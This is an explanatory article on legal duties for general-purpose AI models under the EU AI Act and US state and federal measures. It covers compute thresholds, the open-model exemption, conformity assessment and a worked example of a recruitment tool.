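# Regulatory duties for general-purpose AI models in the EU and the United States

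## What the rules regulate and where they come from

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The usual example is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Since August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed legal duties on companies that offer GPAI models commercially in the EU. California has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful models since January 2026, and New York has passed a similar law. The US Congress has not passed one, and the federal government relies instead on a presidential order and a pledge signed by six companies, both formally voluntary.

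Most of the duties are modest. Developers must document how they made a model, tell an authority that it exists, and report serious incidents. It is less clear whether any of these regimes also has a process for approving a model for release, as medicines regulators do for drugs.

### Models and systems

The AI Act has separate chapters for models and for systems. Suppose a company trains a large language model. The result is a very large file of numbers and some code to run it, which together take in text and produce a likely continuation. The model has no user interface and no particular purpose. A second company then pays for access to the model and builds recruitment software on it. Its engineers write instructions for comparing CVs with a job description, connect the model to a database of applicants, and add a page where a recruiter sees the shortlist. That software is an AI system.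 The language model is one part of it, and the company that trained the model may never have considered recruitment.

According to *Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of the EU's AI Act, legal certainty requires a clear line between GPAI models and AI systems. A model counts as general-purpose because of what it can do, regardless of how its developer sells it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release. Under the same recital, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The line is still somewhat unclear because the Act defines a GPAI model but, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out, contains no general definition of an AI model. Lawyers therefore have to infer the meaning of the wider term from the contrast with systems.

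This split determines who has which duties. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. In the example, the first company is the provider of the model and has the model duties. The recruitment-software company is the provider of the system, and its duties are heavy because CV-sorting software for recruitment is a high-risk use, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. If the first company also sold a recruitment tool, it would have both sets of duties, since the model rules still apply to a model inside a system.

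California's law applies to the company that trains the large model, not to a business that only builds on someone else's model, so it does not cover the recruitment tool.

### How a law about uses acquired a chapter on models

The AI Act grew out of the way the EU regulates products. For toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices, EU law sets out the essential safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. Before selling a product, the maker must show that it meets the requirements through a conformity assessment. The maker can do this alone for many products, but riskier ones must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the purpose. A product that passes can carry the CE mark, and the maker can sell it in every member state.

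Where AI forms part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, the AI Act applies alongside that law. Under Recital 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the Commission may also limit particular AI Act requirements where the product's own law already protects people equally well.

Product law depends on what a product is for, so the European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. The highest tier was uses to be banned outright, followed by high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and the rest, which the law would leave largely alone. The Commission now counts nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Its high-risk examples include CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and software for robot-assisted surgery.

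This works tolerably well for recruitment software, whose maker knows what it is for, but badly for a language model, which has no single intended use. One customer uses the model to rank job applicants, another to write birthday poems, and a third to check software for security holes, so the developer cannot say which risk category it belongs in. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, during the negotiations, made this gap hard to overlook. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made several changes to the proposal, including adding the chapter on GPAI models.

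The chapter exists for two reasons, which lead to different duties. The first is that companies building on a model need information that only its developer has. The recruitment-software company cannot judge its own product properly without knowing what the underlying model can do, where it fails and what data went into it. Recital 101 of the Act gives this as a ground for requiring developers to keep documentation and share it with the companies that build on their models.

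The other reason is that some dangers come from a model's abilities, whatever its customers intend to do with it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Classifying models by intended use would miss these dangers, because providers don't market models for purposes such as making nerve agents. The Act therefore places additional duties on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, a top tier that it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The European Parliament briefing describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities.

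There has been little time to settle what the newer chapter means. In April 2026, Christoph Winter, general editor of the Cambridge commentary on the law, said that many of the most consequential provisions on these models allow more than one reasonable reading (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

### Five kinds of duty

"Compliance" can refer to very different legal duties for a company that wants to sell something. It helps to order these duties by how much each one constrains the company's decision to sell.

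The lightest duty is disclosure. A company must publish certain information and can be penalised if the information is false, but no official checks it before the product is released. The EU requires GPAI providers to publish a summary of their training content, and California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

The next kind of duty is to notify an authority or register with it. The owner of a camera drone in the EU, for example, enters a name in a national register, receives a number and puts it on the drone before flying. The authority then knows who is flying, but it has not assessed the drone's quality. An owner who says the drone is "registered with the aviation authority" is telling the truth, but this tells the customer little. Likewise, when an AI developer notifies the Commission of a model, that does not mean the Commission has assessed it.

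Incident reporting duties apply only after something happens. When a worker falls from a scaffold, for example, the employer has to tell the labour inspectorate, usually within a short time. Incident reporting is stricter than registration because the company has to hand over evidence that may count against it. The AI Act calls the event that triggers a report a "serious incident", while California's law calls it a "critical safety incident", and the two terms cover different lists of events.

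Certification is the first type of rule that a maker must satisfy before selling a product. Before the first sale, a toy maker must check the toy against the safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A gas boiler maker must also have a notified body examine the design. In the AI Act, certification applies to high-risk systems such as the recruitment tool.

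Approval is the strictest form of pre-market regulation. A company with a new medicine must submit its trial results and cannot sell the medicine until an authority approves it. Biscuits and drones, by contrast, can go on sale unless an authority intervenes.

Certification and approval both come before a product is sold, and a refusal of either can keep a product such as a boiler off the market. A notified body certifies a design by checking it against requirements the legislator has already set, whereas an approving authority decides for itself whether the product may go on sale, often by weighing benefits against harms. The duties now in force for GPAI models are mainly disclosure, notification and incident reporting.

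### The instruments and their dates

Seven instruments set out the duties, or voluntary commitments that take their place. Some are statutes backed by penalties, and others have no legal force.

| Instrument | Date | Binding on developers? | Authority | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Chapter V (GPAI models) | Published 12 July 2024 | Yes | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
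| Code of Practice for GPAI models | July 2025 | No; providers choose whether to sign | AI Office | In use as a way to show compliance |
| Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Signed 8 July 2026 | Yes, as an amendment to the AI Act | The AI Act's existing authorities | In force; postpones the high-risk rules |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | In force since 1 January 2026 |
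| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Yes, once it takes effect | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | No; it directs federal agencies | National Security Agency and other agencies | In force; voluntary framework for developers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | No | None with legal powers | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

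The EU's AI Act took effect in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans applied from February 2025. The duties of GPAI providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring them until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, gained its enforcement powers. According to the European Commission, the Office also runs a whistleblower channel for people who work with providers, and another channel for companies that want to report the developer of a model they build on.

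The Code of Practice added detail to the Act's rules during that first year. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes it as voluntary guidance for demonstrating compliance with the Act's binding rules. A provider that declines to sign the Code must still meet its duties under the Act.

High-risk systems have followed a slower timetable. Under the original Act, the last of their rules would have applied by August 2027. The Digital Omnibus moved the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The European Union regulation attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The Commission asked the European standards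 bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The European Parliament briefing records that the first finished standard, on quality management, arrived in October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, barely a week before many of the Act's rules were due to apply.

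The chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition to the EU's AI Act, but it applies before the high-risk rules, which the Commission designed first. The AI Office can already act against a company whose language model is used in a recruitment tool. The high-risk rules for the tool itself, which were written with job applicants in mind, do not apply for another year.

American law on these models began in the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the California statute as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. By October 2025, New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.

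It is uncertain how long regulation in this field will be left to the states. Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft in Washington would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Meanwhile, the president has acted without Congress, directing federal agencies in an order of 2 June to design a voluntary arrangement through which developers could show the government certain models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The arrangement is hard to assess from outside because it was still unpublished on 9 September, when policy advocates urged the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

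Three weeks later, President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI business is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. The text allows that lawmakers might one day turn its measures into law.

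The accord originally had no timetable, but the White House published one on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

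## Which models the duties cover

Most of the tests for coverage depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU sets thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times the EU's upper threshold.

### General-purpose models in the EU

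Article 3(63) of the AI Act requires a GPAI model to have "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks and uses. The Act has no measure for these. Developers can't easily count tasks either, because translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer a simpler test. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs mainly because a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

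The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is based on Recital 98, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The Commission says training a model of that size takes roughly 10^23 FLOP, but parameter count is only a loose guide to training compute. Of the eight unnamed models the Commission checked, one with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, and one with only 600 million exceeded it because its developer used about eleven times as much text as was used for the larger model.

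The test is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech may use 10^24 FLOP and produce text, but it doesn't meet the definition if transcription is all it does well. A music generator that sings lyrics is excluded for the same reason, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities meets the definition. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is risky.

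### The systemic-risk tier

A model can enter the top tier in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a GPAI model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception.

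The Commission accepts that the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" changes as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold is a fixed number, 10^25. A model just above it could therefore be well behind the most advanced models and still be in the top tier until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. The threshold was still 10^25 after this summer's amendments to the Act.

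The second route is designation. The Commission can place a GPAI model in the top tier on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the first route. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
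- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
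- the number of registered end-users

Designation can apply to a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, but however dangerous the model is, it must still meet the basic definition of a GPAI model.

### The American tests

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. "Foundation model" is close to the EU's term and means a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer.

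A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a high-revenue parent company can't avoid the test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. A start-up frontier developer that has raised billions from investors but sells little is not large. It must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it does not have to publish a safety framework.

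New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures. Under the federal order of June 2026, the government instead designates a "covered frontier model" according to what the model can do, so a developer can't tell from its training budget alone whether a model will be covered.

### Working out a model's compute

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

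Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

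Suppose a company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's upper threshold but only 36% of California's. The company would have all of the EU's model duties but none under SB 53, unless it had also trained a model above California's threshold. The table shows the results of the same formula for other dense language models.

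| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | EU status | California status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | Probably not a GPAI model | Not a frontier model |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | GPAI model | Not a frontier model |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | GPAI model | Not a frontier model |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
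| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. Providers can use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Low-precision operations count the same as other operations, even though they take fewer computing resources.

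The total under SB 53 includes the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

The company with the 400-billion-parameter model can use another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP before it reaches California's threshold of 10^26. In reinforcement learning, each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so the company would need about 20 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than it used in the original run. But if it keeps building new versions on the same base model, the compute for each one is added to the total, and the company could become a frontier developer without ever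 doing a single run of 10^26 FLOP.

The EU also counts computation cumulatively. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes pre-training (the main initial run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model has written. Under the guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Computation for safety testing and failed experiments is excluded. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table would enter the top tier after another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half of what its first run used.

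### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many businesses fine-tune a model they did not make. For example, a recruitment-software company might train its supplier's language model further on old job applications. The AI Act doesn't specify when this makes the company the provider of a new model. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is this significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

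For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold is a third of its training compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of job applications would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, 50,000 times less than the threshold. Most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and few modifications currently reach it, according to the guidelines.

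If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company modifying the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it didn't know the model's compute, but a company that did know could use more than three times as much before becoming one.

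A company that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified one is too, and the company must meet that tier's duties, including assessing and reducing the risks. California has no one-third rule. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test, so lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model should not be enough.

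### Open models

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers that publish their models for anyone to download don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. Providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that an open model already gives people much of the information the documents would contain. It may still reveal little about the training data, so the provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

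The exemption is narrower than the everyday meaning of "open-source". The provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. Anyone must be free to use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. A provider also loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own website and visitors must pay or see advertisements. The provider can still sell optional support, and it can forbid some dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

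The exemption doesn't apply to providers of models in the systemic-risk tier. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would qualify if it released the model under a suitable licence, but the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have the same duties whether it released the model or kept it private. There is a case for this, since a provider can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and publishing the parameters doesn't reduce the risk of misuse. SB 53's definitions make no exception for open models of any size.

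### How well compute measures risk

The laws use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate the total before training begins, because they have to reserve chips months ahead. The Commission expects them to make this estimate. Benchmark tests require a model that is at least partly trained, and according to Recital 111, some abilities may become clear only after release. Compute is also easier to agree on than whether a model is "advanced", since two engineers with the same records should get similar totals. Outsiders can often make a rough estimate if the developer has published the model's size or its chip-hours.

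The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. As training methods improve, developers can get the same performance from fewer operations, so a capable model may stay under a threshold it would once have exceeded. But as chips get cheaper, more models of ordinary ability exceed the threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) says that many language models on the market would already count as systemically risky under the 10^25 test, and that advances in reinforcement learning and efficiency were undermining the test even before the EU had properly implemented it.

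Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "parent", which can pass on much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent from the student's total. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of private training text for a 30-billion-parameter student, generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 9 × 10^23, for a total of 4.9 × 10^24. That is about half the EU's upper threshold, even though the student's abilities come from a model well above it.

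Hacker and colleagues also argue, more fundamentally, that a fairly small model can do widespread damage if it is deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while a huge one that few people use may do little. They see no reason why mass discrimination should be "systemic" only when it comes from the most advanced models. If thousands of employers used the same modest CV-ranking model, for instance, one bias could affect applicants across a whole labour market. I think this is a stronger objection to the 10^25 presumption than to the Act as a whole, because the Commission can designate a model based on its impact, and Annex XIII lists reach among the criteria. Hacker and colleagues reply that the annex is still tied to a definition of systemic risk that covers only the most advanced models.

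The Act has several risk levels for AI systems but only two for GPAI models, which either pose systemic risk or do not. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises this as a departure from proportionate regulation. The duties do increase abruptly at 10^25. The Commission softens the increase a little by asking for safety measures in proportion to a model's risks, but a provider whose model is just below the threshold has no duty to assess those risks.

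Regulators know that compute is an imperfect measure. The European Commission published six outside studies in October 2025, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities and another on judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour compute. The legislature would then decide on any change.

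### A biology model that escapes

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for developing medicines, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier. They based this judgement on the model's documentation rather than on experiments, and acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much to the real-world danger.

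The EU's duties don't seem to apply to ESM3, even if it is dangerous. The Act doesn't specify whether a model can be "general" within a single field such as protein biology. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, which counts towards generality under Recital 98. But under the Commission's guidelines, the signs of generality are the ability to generate human language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models normally outside the definition. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can use it only to designate models that are already general-purpose.

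Qureshi and colleagues consider language the main obstacle to coverage because they put the smallest version's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the lower EU threshold. That figure looks like a mistake. They also report that this version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP under the 6ND formula (six times parameters times tokens). Their figure is much closer to the formula's result for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which is the one anyone can download, therefore appears to fail the compute test as well as the language test.

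Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission drop the language requirement from its guidelines, but that alone would not bring the downloadable version of ESM3 over the 10^23 threshold. The Commission could instead read "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3 under Annex XIII, which would not require a change in the law. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would address the problem most directly, but the Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it.

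## Conformity assessment in the EU and why models are outside it

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it. Article 43 sets out the procedure, which most providers can carry out themselves. Providers of GPAI models have no such procedure, even for models in the systemic-risk tier.

### From requirements to CE mark

The provider starts with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. It must give customers clear instructions and make sure a person can oversee the system. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no numbers for this. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures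 for designing, testing and changing its products.

The conformity assessment procedure depends on how the system is used. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under eight points. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8, which include hiring, education and credit scoring, follow a procedure called internal control, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

Under internal control, described in Annex VI, the provider assesses its own AI system without an outside body. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider can then start selling without waiting for outside approval, though an authority may ask for the documents later.

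Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces, come under point 1 and may need a notified body. *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, shows that a biometric provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission may write when standards are missing. A provider that has applied the standards only in part, or has none to apply, must go to a notified body.

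A harmonised standard is a technical document that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then treat the system as compliant on the points the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

The only standard finished so far covers quality management, which is a separate duty from the requirements in Section 2, so it doesn't let biometric providers avoid a notified body. If standards and common specifications for the Section 2 requirements are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body.

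Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model inside the system, including the parameters. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for an Annex III use. It then audits the provider periodically. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

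AI inside a regulated product such as a medical device follows the product's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. Manufacturers can still assess their own products if the product's law allows it and they have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already handle these products can also assess the AI if they meet conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

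After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is software, and the notified body's number if one was involved. The provider also registers most Annex III systems in an EU database before sale.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider decided on in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

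### What model providers do instead

Chapter V, on GPAI models, requires none of these steps, so the provider of a model does not have to sign a declaration of conformity, add a CE mark or hire a notified body. The Omnibus added a list of codes that describe what each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI systems, including those built on GPAI models, but no code covers the models themselves.

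A notified body's checks depend on a product's intended purpose, and a language model has no single intended purpose. Chapter V of the AI Act instead gives model providers separate ways to show compliance.

A model provider still has duties, and the Commission can ask how it is meeting them. Under Articles 53 and 55, the provider can show compliance in three ways. It can rely on the Code of Practice. Once a harmonised standard for GPAI models exists, it can follow that and get a presumption of conformity. Or it can show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. Under Recital 117, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers may use alternative means even when a code or standard is available.

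### What signing the Code does

A company that signs the Code promises to follow it. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission said in its invitation to sign (European Commission, 2025) that it would focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. It also takes their commitments into account when it sets fines.

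Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity and that such codes have limited legal effect. If a provider had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to show in a dispute that the model still fell short of the law. Following the Code gives a provider good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still decide that the evidence isn't enough in a particular case. No one examines a model when its provider signs the Code. The provider fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office.

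Under the original Article 56, the Commission could have approved the Code through a formal legal act and given it "general validity" across the EU, though lawyers disagreed about what that would mean for companies that had not signed. The Omnibus removed this approval power. The Commission now only assesses whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result.

Signing the Code is legally voluntary, but companies that refuse face extra work. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects them to tell the AI Office what they are doing instead, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. They can also expect more requests for information, since the AI Office knows less about how they work. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,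 initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 names, still including those five, along with Anthropic and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Some small companies were no longer on it, such as Accexible, which had still been listed in April.

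xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign at all. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either. The most capable open-weight models now come from China, so many European businesses that build on downloaded models are using ones whose developers have made no commitment under the Code.

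### Standards for models

No harmonised standard for GPAI models exists, and none is close. Article 40 allows the Commission to ask for one. Its requests to the standards bodies must cover the rules for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", the duties in Chapter V (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ai-act-law.eu). *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to see how the Code worked in practice before starting on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

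There is a reasonable argument for waiting to write a standard for models. The standards bodies work by consensus and have already missed two deadlines for high-risk systems, even though they had decades of product law to draw on. A standard for testing frontier models could be out of date before they finished it, while the Commission can have the Code revised more quickly. But until a standard exists, no model provider can get a presumption of conformity, however careful it is. Under Article 53, the Code is a stopgap until standards arrive, which may take most of the decade.

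### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

The recruitment-software company's tool uses another company's language model to rank job applicants. Article 6 exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Ranking applicants involves profiling them, so the tool is high-risk. From 2 December 2027, the company must complete the internal control procedure before selling a new tool of this kind.

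The toolmaker assesses the whole tool, including the model it did not make. The model's provider has its own duties under Chapter V, but neither it nor a notified body takes a formal part in the assessment. A national authority supervises the toolmaker, and the AI Office supervises the model provider. The employer who buys the tool must follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee its use.

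Suppose the toolmaker tests for sex discrimination. It prepares 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, which is typically male in one and typically female in the other. The tool shortlists 300 of the men and 270 of the women. The Act does not set a threshold for an unacceptable gap, so the toolmaker has to decide whether this one is acceptable, explain the decision in the technical documentation, and reduce the gap if necessary, perhaps by removing names before the model receives the CVs. It then signs its own declaration of conformity.

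The data requirement is harder to meet. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The toolmaker can vouch for its own test CVs and any fine-tuning data it used, but not for the trillions of words its supplier trained the model on, most of which it will never see. The Act does not specify how far back through the model's training data the toolmaker has to look.

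The toolmaker depends on its supplier for this and much else. Chapter V entitles it to some documentation about the model. Article 25(4), as the Omnibus amended it, also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the toolmaker needs to comply fully with the Act. A useful agreement would cover known weaknesses, access for testing, and advance notice of changes. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty, which gives a small toolmaker some leverage over a much larger supplier.

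Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from the requirement for a written agreement, but the exemption does not cover GPAI models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may therefore need a written agreement with a company that builds on it, even one the developer has never heard of. The licence might serve as that agreement, though open licences normally disclaim any duty to help.

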